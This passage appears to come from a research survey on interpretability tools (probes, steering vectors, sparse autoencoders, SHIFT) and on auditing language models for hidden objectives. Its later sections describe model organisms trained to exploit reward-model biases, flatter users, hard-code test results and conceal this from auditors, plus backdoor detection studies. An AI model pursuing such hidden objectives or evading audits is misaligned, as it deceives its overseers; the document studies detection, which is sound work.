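Of the two proxies in the product reviews, negation is naturally more common in negative reviews (64%, compared with 30% of positive ones), while the first person is about equally common in both. Yet after training on texts with the same artificial correlation, the probes were more sensitive to the first person. The correlation in the probes' training data therefore mattered more than any natural link between the concepts.

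### Why a probe mixes two concepts

The simplest kind of probe shows how this happens. Let activations move by the vector $a$ when the opinion of the service changes and by $b$ when the opinion of the food changes. A difference-of-means probe subtracts the average activation for bad service from the average for good service. If food and service agree in a share $\rho$ of the training reviews, the result is

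$$w = \mathbb{E}[h \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid T=0] = a + (2\rho - 1)\,b,$$

where $h$ stands for the activations. At 90% agreement, the probe is $a + 0.8b$. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a change in the food then moves the score 0.8 times as far as a change in the service. In Klein's simulation with perpendicular directions, the figure was about 0.75 for the standard probes.

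At 50% agreement, the food term drops out of the formula and the probe is just $a$. In the experiments, decorrelated training removed most of the systematic effect. For the most accurate probes, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in the biographies and product reviews. It fell less for restaurant reviews, to between 0.02 and 0.28 with Qwen, and individual reviews still shifted by more than the average suggests because some of the shifts cancelled out.

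One possible reason, based on the formula, is that even when $w = a$, a change in the food moves the score by $a \cdot b$, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Inside the language model, the food and service directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. Balanced training data cannot change this overlap, although more flexible probes can partly avoid its effect.

A probe is thus a second model and can learn its own proxy. The language model might represent food and service separately while the probe adds them together. Klein points out that these experiments measure what a probe's score tracks in the text, not what the language model computes with it.

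### Choosing probes on conflict cases

One remedy is to choose among probes by their AUC on texts where the intended concept and the proxy disagree. For Qwen, this lowered sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54 and sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.13, while AUC fell by at most 0.012 on average. However, a high AUC on these texts does not prove that a probe is good. The score $-N$, where $N$ is the proxy, ranks them perfectly because the proxy always has the opposite value to the concept.

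Klein got better results by adding probes that first delete the direction in which activations vary with the proxy. When Klein then used conflict cases to choose among all the probes, Qwen's figures fell to 0.34 for food and 0.03 for gender.

Both remedies need texts labelled for the proxy, so someone must already have thought of that proxy. The edits are also imperfect. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged 12% to 22% of them wrong, mostly because the edits changed the strength of the opinion. These errors matter less for the restaurant reviews, where people wrote the edits and the effects were largest.

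### Predicting the activations from the concepts

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of an ordinary probe. Their encoding probe predicts a network's activations from a list of known features of the input, then leaves out one group of features at a time. Write $\mathrm{UV}$ for the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the prediction misses. The contribution of group $i$ is

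$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{UV}(\text{all groups except } i) - \mathrm{UV}(\text{all groups}).$$

This puts different features on the same scale. Ordinary probes on one speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures do not show which feature has more influence on the activations, because a feature can be easy to read and still account for little of the variation.

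Many words are almost always nouns or almost always verbs, so a probe for parts of speech may be recognising individual words instead. The method can also test for this common confusion, because if grammar adds nothing to the prediction once the words are known, the probe is probably recognising words. Shen and colleagues found that grammar and word meaning each contributed information that the other did not, in both text and speech models.

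Encoding probes work less well the more strongly two features are correlated. If food and service agree in 90% of reviews, their correlation is 0.8, and service predicts $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the variation in food. Only the other 36% can count as food's own contribution. If the two always agree, leaving out either one makes no difference, because the other provides the same information. Both contributions are then measured as zero, however strongly the network represents each feature. The method also only observes activations, so it cannot show how the network uses them.

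### Adding a direction and watching the behaviour

One can test what a network does with a direction by changing the activations along it. A steering vector is a direction added to a language model's activations to change its output, for example to make its answers more polite. Researchers usually compute it with the difference-of-means formula again, subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. If the polite prompts are also more formal, the vector contains both politeness and formality, so making the model more polite with it does not show that it represents politeness alone.

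Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$, the scores $o$ that the model gives to possible next words change roughly in proportion:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v.$$

The matrix $J$ holds the derivative of every output with respect to every activation. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to a vector $v$ does not change $v$'s effect on the output. Infinitely many vectors therefore fit the same behaviour.

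The algebra is right, but it is less clear that directions like $v_0$ exist in practice. $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, and a single $v_0$ would have to be inert for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for inert directions by measuring how activations varied over 200 prompts, and found that the activations used only a small part of the space. But activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so most of a space with 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions would look unused for any model. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between this measurement and the proof.

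Their main experiment added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two language models. On average, this changed the measured trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. The raw outputs changed much more. For formality in the Qwen model, the steering vector moved the next-word scores by a distance of 43.7, and the added direction moved them a further 40.9. The original and altered vectors were therefore equivalent only in their effect on the measured trait.

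This narrower result still matters for correlated features. Someone who measures only politeness cannot tell a vector for politeness from a vector for politeness plus another feature. They could tell the two apart by measuring the other feature as well, but they would first have to identify what it might be.

### How a sparse autoencoder can merge two features

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid the need to name concepts in advance. They approximate the activations $h$ as a sum of dictionary entries,

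$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, v_i,$$

where each $v_i$ is a direction, $f_i(h)$ is how active that entry is, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation and usually also penalises the total activity, so that few entries are active at once. People then read the texts that activate an entry most and give it a label.

Training uses no labels, so no labeler can introduce a correlation, but correlations in the texts can still cause problems. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few entries tends to merge correlated features.

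The smallest case has one entry and two features. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that stand for a wall and a coin. The coin appears only beside a wall. The wall is alone with probability $p$, and both objects are present with probability $q$. The single entry is a mixture,

$$v = \cos\theta\, u_1 + \sin\theta\, u_2,$$

where an angle of zero means that it represents the wall only. When the wall is alone, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. When both are present, it is $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$. The expected error is

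$$L(\theta) = p\,\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

and it is smallest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{p}.$$

The best angle is therefore above zero if the coin ever appears. With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, it is about 17°, and the entry is $0.96u_1 + 0.29u_2$. The error falls from 0.100 for a pure wall entry to 0.070 for the mixture. The researchers call this hedging because the training objective favors getting two features roughly right over getting one exactly right.

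If the wall never appears alone, the best angle is 45° and the entry represents both objects equally. A larger dictionary would not help, because one merged entry with an activity of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ reproduces the pair perfectly and has a lower penalty than two separate entries, which need a total activity of 2.

With weaker correlations, the size of the dictionary does matter. In the toy experiments, an autoencoder with an entry for each feature learned the features correctly when they were merely correlated. When one feature occurred only with the other, it showed a different fault, called absorption. For example, an entry for American cities might stay inactive for New York because New York has its own entry. Someone who removed the entry for American cities would then miss New York.

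To look for hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new entries to trained autoencoders of different sizes and continued the training. If the old entries had contained parts of features that now had their own entries, they should change along the directions of the new ones. The old entries changed in this way more than chance would explain at every size tested, from 128 to 65,536 entries, though much less in the large autoencoders. This shows that hedging is common, but not how much of a particular proxy an entry contains.

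### Entries that look separate but have mixed effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders and probes on concepts whose correlations they controlled. They generated about 382,000 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They then made some pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more and more often in the data used to train the tools.

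Probes recovered the concepts best up to a correlation of 0.9 between concepts, although their performance started to decline above 0.5. One type of autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, kept about the same score even at a correlation of 1. The score is the correlation between a concept and its best-matching entry, so it does not establish that the autoencoder had separated the two concepts. An entry that added two unrelated concepts together would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each.

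By the usual measures, most autoencoder entries responded to only one concept, though each concept was spread over many entries. It typically took about ten to predict a concept as well as possible. The team then intervened, raising the entry most closely linked to a concept to five times its highest normal activity and recording how this affected every concept. For concept $i$, with $\Delta_{ij}$ as the effect on concept $j$ of steering the entry for $i$, the selectivity is

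$$\mathrm{Sel}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_{ij}|}.$$

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84 for the three types of autoencoder in the main comparison. This means the unintended effects, summed over several concepts, were larger than the intended effect, though no single one was necessarily larger. Training on strongly rather than weakly correlated sentences made no consistent difference.

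When the team raised two entries at once, the effect was also almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Two entries can therefore be independent in this sense even if each changes several concepts.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the side effects. An activity five times the normal maximum takes the model well outside its usual range. The team also measured each concept with another probe, at the model's last layer, and some of the apparent side effects might come from these measuring probes. The team checked that the probes predicted the other concepts no better than chance, but the score $T + 0.7N$ would pass that check. With a cut-off between 0.7 and 1, its yes-or-no answers depend only on $T$, even though the score still changes with $N$.

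### Chance associations among thousands of entries

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, so some will seem related to any given concept by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. The software makes an artificial copy of each entry's activity that has the same correlations with the other entries but no link of its own to the answer. It then fits a classifier to the originals and copies together. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights of an entry and its copy, the entry's score is

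$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

If an entry is irrelevant, its score against its copy is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. On movie reviews, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active entries in a small language model, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. If its assumptions about the distribution of activity hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries.

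Enkhbayar describes this as separating real computational patterns from spurious correlations, but "spurious" can refer to either a chance association or a proxy. Knockoffs guard against chance associations, which disappear in a new sample of the same kind. A proxy such as food sentiment really is correlated with service sentiment in the data, so the method may correctly select it. The test also uses the reviews' labels, not the language model's outputs, so it cannot show which entries the model relies on.

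### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best evidence for sparse autoencoders comes from a method called SHIFT. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied it to classifiers trained to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the proxy, gender, always agreed with the answer.

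The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small language model. They then proceeded in four steps:

1. Use a form of integrated gradients to find the autoencoder entries that most affected the classifier's answers.
2. Read texts that activate each entry, and decide whether it has anything to do with the task.
3. Set the irrelevant entries to zero.
4. Retrain the final classifier on the same biased biographies, with those entries still switched off.

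They did this with two language models, judging 55 of 67 entries irrelevant in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the irrelevant entries concerned gender. The table shows results on balanced biographies, which include male nurses and female professors. "Gender" is the share of answers that matched the person's gender, so 50% means no dependence on it. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of profession and gender.

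| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random entries removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
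| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

After retraining, the classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data, even though gender and profession were perfectly correlated in their labeled examples. Removing random entries had no effect. These results are evidence that the original classifiers relied on gender and that reading their activations could reveal that reliance.

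### Was the test too easy?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a similar result without an autoencoder. It trains a classifier on the biased biographies after deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The best version had an accuracy of 93.7% on balanced data and 89.2% for the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining.

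The post also reports that much of SHIFT's success comes from removing entries for individual words. Removing only the ten entries at the start of the network, before it has combined any words, gave 85.6% accuracy without retraining, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, with 58.5% on the worst group. The experiment therefore shows that SHIFT can remove a proxy carried by a few obvious words, but it is much weaker evidence about proxies that a model has to infer from a whole text.

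Deleting words requires someone to know already that gender is the problem, while SHIFT could in principle reveal it. But the people who judged the entries had also chosen the dataset, so the experiment did not test whether someone who didn't already know about the problem would have noticed it.

Later versions replaced the human judge. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model decided which entries to remove. Scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81, so its decisions made little difference to which autoencoders came out best. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, leaves out the judge altogether. It trains a probe on the proxy itself, such as gender, and removes the entries that most affect that probe. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves,

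$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy and "ideal" refers to a probe trained directly on the intended concept. Putting the figures for SHIFT without retraining into this formula gives 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

The automatic test is useful for comparing autoencoders because a high score requires separate entries for the two concepts. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the test uses only two datasets. The test also measures something different from the original experiment, because its probe is trained on gender labels. The proxy is therefore already known, and nobody has to recognise it among the entries.

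### What the people who read the entries supplied

Nothing in the biased biographies showed that "nurse" was the intended answer and "woman" the proxy. The autoencoder revealed an entry for female pronouns, but the researchers had to supply the distinction themselves by judging that entry irrelevant to being a nurse.

They also had help from a large general collection of texts, in which plenty of women are not nurses. They labelled each entry by looking at the passages in this collection that activated it. In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, an essay on the purpose of SHIFT, one of the method's developers expects that the biased biographies alone would have been enough, because an entry that responds only to "she" and "her" is easy to recognise. Strictly speaking, with those biographies alone they could not have ruled out an entry that responds to female pronouns only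 when they refer to a nurse. That would be an odd thing for a language model to learn, but such alternatives could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler concepts.

### When changing activations can settle the question

Intervening on a network's activations can show which of two correlated features it uses, even when an ordinary test on the training levels can't. Suppose a game network has one internal unit for coins and another for walls, and its value estimate depends on only one of them. The two units are always active together in training, but an experimenter can switch off the coin unit and leave the wall unit on. If the estimate falls from 10 to 0, the network was using the coin unit. The experimenter can learn this without building a level where the coin is away from the wall.

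The experiment works only if the network has separate units for the coin and the wall and the experimenter has labelled them correctly. If a single unit represents "coin beside a wall", the experimenter cannot switch off one feature without the other. Training does little to produce separate units when the coin and the wall always appear together.

The professor and nurse classifiers are a more favorable case for these methods. Gender and profession were perfectly correlated in the classifiers' own training data, but the underlying language models had already learned from a huge range of texts in which the two vary separately. Those models were therefore likely to represent gender and profession separately, and training the classifier only determined which one it used. The same may be true of other proxies that are familiar from ordinary text. It is less likely for a network trained from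 scratch on one narrow task, like the CoinRun agent.

When two concepts are close, it may be impossible to label their entries even if they are separate. The developer's essay considers one classifier that detects whether a statement is true and another that detects whether intelligent people would believe it. The two give the same answer on every statement that people can check. An autoencoder might well find an entry for each, but the passages that activate them would look alike to a human reader, who couldn't tell which one to remove. An entry that tracked how clever the questioner was would be a warning sign if it affected which answer the model chose and not just the wording.

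## Can tools identify the objective a language model was trained on?

Developers often train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters usually recognise a correct answer, a model that aims to be correct earns nearly the same reward as one that aims to please the rater. These objectives are hard to tell apart for the same reason as collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level, but they are harder to test. An attribution map can at least mark the coin's pixels, and an experimenter can move the coin. Neither is possible with correctness or the rater's approval, because no word in a question stands for them.

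An experimenter can instead write conflict cases, which are questions where the rater would prefer a wrong answer. This requires knowing the right answer and predicting the rater's mistake, which is easy for a common misconception but hard for a question that experts dispute. The results can also be ambiguous, because a model that repeats a user's error may be seeking approval or may be treating the user's opinion as evidence.

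Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, say that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. In one of their experiments, a language model moved through a maze with a key that was useless because there was no door. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. These results could mean that the model valued the key slightly, or that it had learned from other text that keys are for collecting.

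### A label that always marks the right answer

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) made one of two competing objectives visible in the text. They fine-tuned (further trained) three language models on multiple-choice questions, with "(Reward: 5)" after the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" after every other option. All the training answers were correct, so "solve the problem" and "choose the option with the high reward" fitted the data equally well.

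When they moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained on the same questions without labels did so 12% to 16% of the time. With no labels in the test, the fine-tuned models still got 72% to 78% of the questions right on average, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

It is less clear what the models had learned to pursue. A nonsense word, "Florp", worked as well as "Reward" in training, so the training result did not depend on the idea of reward. One model trained with "Reward" also followed star ratings (91.3%) and quality labels (80%) to wrong options, as if its goal were to choose whatever had the highest rating. But when the right option had the tag "(Correct answer)", models of the same type followed a misplaced reward only 13.8% of the time. Jia and Wu caution that dependence on a cue does not establish that a model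 has an internal goal. They studied only behaviour and did not try interpretability tools on these models.

### Auditing games

Nobody has a reliable list of the objectives a commercial model has learned, so researchers test auditing tools on models in which they have planted a behaviour. They often call such a model a model organism. In an auditing game, the auditors don't know what the behaviour is.

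The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human rater, and to conceal that it was doing so. This objective is close to "please the rater". *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that there were 52 biases, and *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four blinded teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. But the game used only one altered model, so it cannot show how often a team would report such an objective in a normal model.

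AuditBench makes the game repeatable by using an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, one per copy. The behaviours included flattering users, agreeing with users who are wrong, and hard-coding test results to fake solutions to programming problems. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, with chat transcripts that demonstrate it or with invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and in most conditions had one extra tool. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

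With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, raised this to 58.0%. A second language model writes many varied openings, and the model under study continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Without the second model, the same technique did no better than chat.

White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped much less. The results depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

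- On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.
- On transcript-trained models with the same weaker training, they left it at about 34%.
- On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The most useful white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and one kind of steering vector. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 for some document-trained models that argued against regulating AI. In the same test, activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two black-box tools succeeded in 15.

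In one case, the investigator did not work out that a model was hard-coding test results. The autoencoder found active entries about the input and output formats of programming problems. These entries describe the subject of the problems and not the model's aim, so a model with the rival objective of solving them honestly might well have the same entries active.

Later methods compare an altered model with the original. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the strongest direction of change in the weights. This substantially improved results on AuditBench's document-trained models, but results on the transcript-trained ones stayed near the baseline. A black-box method that amplifies differences between the two models' outputs did equally well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) likewise found that an ordinary language model was about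 as good as a sparse autoencoder at describing how two models differ.

### The planting method affects the score

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any large difference in a tool's success between these models would then come mainly from the training method.

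Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers, which is closer to how an unintended objective would arise. The rate was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of another altered model. A tool's score on models made in one way is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on models made in another.

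Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce as output. The lens revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). So a tool may fail on a test model because planting the behaviour damaged it.

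Wang and colleagues also built medical models with planted shortcuts. One model leans towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They measured how often a model gives the biased answer with and without the patient's sex in the case description. Comparing the two rates shows whether the model responds to the proxy or just gives that diagnosis too often.

### Models that follow a known rule

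Researchers can check more precisely by training a model to follow a rule they wrote themselves. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando* with 720 small language models. Each model receives ten facts about something, such as a car, and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy it. Its hidden rule uses one to four of those facts. An AI auditor sees ten of the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicts the model's answers to new cases.

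The models also differ in how they explain themselves. Some learned to give the true rule as their reason, some to give a false one, and some were not trained to give a reason. The table shows the auditor's accuracy in percent.

| Evidence besides the ten answers | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
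| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients and relevance patching, a related method, were the only tools that consistently helped. Their advantage was larger for identifying which facts the rule used. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly named facts, relevance patching scored 78.4, compared with 61.6 for the ten answers alone. The scores that gradients and relevance patching gave a fact depended strongly on whether it was part of the rule, while the logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact it was, whether or not the model used it.

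The logit lens may have done poorly partly because the models were damaged. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most of their general ability.

Pando lacks the ambiguity in CoinRun, because nothing in its design makes one fact duplicate another. Researchers could add this ambiguity by making two facts about the car, such as its colour and brand, always change together in training. Testing the model on cars where the two facts vary independently would then show which one it uses, and researchers could check the attribution scores against that result.

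Compiled models offer even more certainty, because software translates a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, so every step of the computation is known. A researcher could compile one program that reads the coin and another that reads the wall, then check whether a tool gives different results for them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends that a method recover a known mechanism, where one exists, before anyone applies it to an opaque model. Failing such a test would count against a tool much more than passing would count in its favor, since compiled weights are far tidier than the weights that training produces.

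### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviours that arose by themselves. In one example, the language model Gemma misread a short function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", giving the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b", which is a decorrelated test on text, reduced the errors to 1 in 30 attempts.

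The team used thousands of such edits to test three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a system that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Another language model had to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a planted behaviour often appears in the activations as something that has no place in the conversation, such as a secret word, while in a natural case the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The system that writes sentences produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

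This is discouraging for telling rival objectives apart, since any model that answers questions for people probably has concepts of both correctness and approval. However, the tools in the study could only read activations, so it does not show whether changing activations would help. The study also did not test gradient-based methods, the only family that helped in Pando.

### Alarms about normal models

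AuditBench's success rates come only from models with a planted behaviour, so they include no false-alarm rate. That rate can be very high. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an AI auditor reported a hidden policy in 10 of 10 runs on an altered model and in 9 of 10 on a clean one. It named the right trigger in 9 runs on the altered model and in none on the clean one, so the trigger it named was much more informative than whether it reported a policy. But only one model of each kind was tested, so the repeated runs show only how consistent the auditor was about those two models.

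Other studies do use matched pairs. In Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues' *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained two networks that performed almost identically on harmless data, but gave one a hidden harmful behaviour. Another team had to identify the altered network. For image classifiers, methods based on adversarial attacks (small input changes designed to cause errors) always identified it when the team had hints, while integrated gradients and other methods gave mixed results. For language models, the methods that worked needed hints about where to look. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining 3% to 25% of a model's parameters can distinguish altered models from controls that lack only the hidden behaviour.

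In all these pairs, one model has something the other lacks, and many detection methods rely on this difference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, compares a suspect model with a reference that matches it on harmless text. The paper excludes behaviours without a narrow trigger, because the reference would learn those too. An aim of pleasing the rater could affect almost every answer, which would leave no harmless text for the comparison.

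A test for rival objectives needs pairs of models that each have a different objective but behave the same way in training. None of these benchmarks contains such pairs, and there seems to be no published one that does. Jia and Wu's models come close. On one set of science questions, they trained models with three random seeds on labels that were always right, and three more on labels that were right half the time. The first group followed a misplaced label in 94.6% of cases and the second in 5.3%. Running attribution methods on both groups would be a good start, but the groups had different training data and the proxy was a visible piece of text.

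### How to build the missing test

Suppose the rival objectives are "give the correct answer" and "give the answer this rater approves". The rater could be a program that grades answers correctly except in one area, such as medicine, where it accepts certain common misconceptions. If the training questions avoid that area, both objectives give the same reward throughout training. Questions from that area can then serve as the conflict cases.

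The hard part is producing models that pursue different objectives after the same training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe a technique that could help. They taught a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, while "Bob" did the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to questions marked A. Across five seeds, the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions when they were marked B.

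For rival objectives, both characters would give the same answers in training and differ only on the medical questions. The team's mathematical model of training predicts what would happen. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of two characters that both earn the highest reward $r^*$, and $\bar R$ is the average reward of the whole mixture, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2} = (w_1 - w_2)\,(r^* - \bar R).$$

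While worse characters remain, $\bar R$ is below $r^*$ and the more common of the two increases its lead over the other. Once only these two are left, $\bar R = r^*$ and their shares stop changing. A model that began as a 60:40 mixture of just these two would therefore stay that way and pursue different objectives from one answer to the next. An experimenter who wants one clear objective should start with nearly all the weight on it. Real training can also change the characters themselves, so the experimenter would still have to run the conflict test on each finished model.

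An auditor might detect traces of the preparatory training instead of the objective, so both groups should have the same kind and amount of preparation, and neither should use a telltale name like Alice. It would also make sense to repeat the test with several planting methods, given how much the method affected the results for submarines and cakes.

The auditors should not see any answers to the conflict cases. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit that explains why. Let $D$ be the answers an auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new question $X$. If $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the given evidence, then

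$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the answer beyond the other evidence. If $D$ already shows how the model handles conflict cases, the tool can add little. Auditors with and without the tool should see the same ordinary answers. A third group could write its own conflict cases to show how well questioning the model works without the tool.

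The test also needs enough models. With ten trained towards each objective, an auditor who guessed would get at least 15 of the 20 right about 2% of the time. A score of 15 would still be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 51% to 91%, and repeated audits of the same model would not narrow this range much. The set should also include some models trained towards neither objective, and auditors should be free to answer "neither", so that the test can measure a false-alarm rate.
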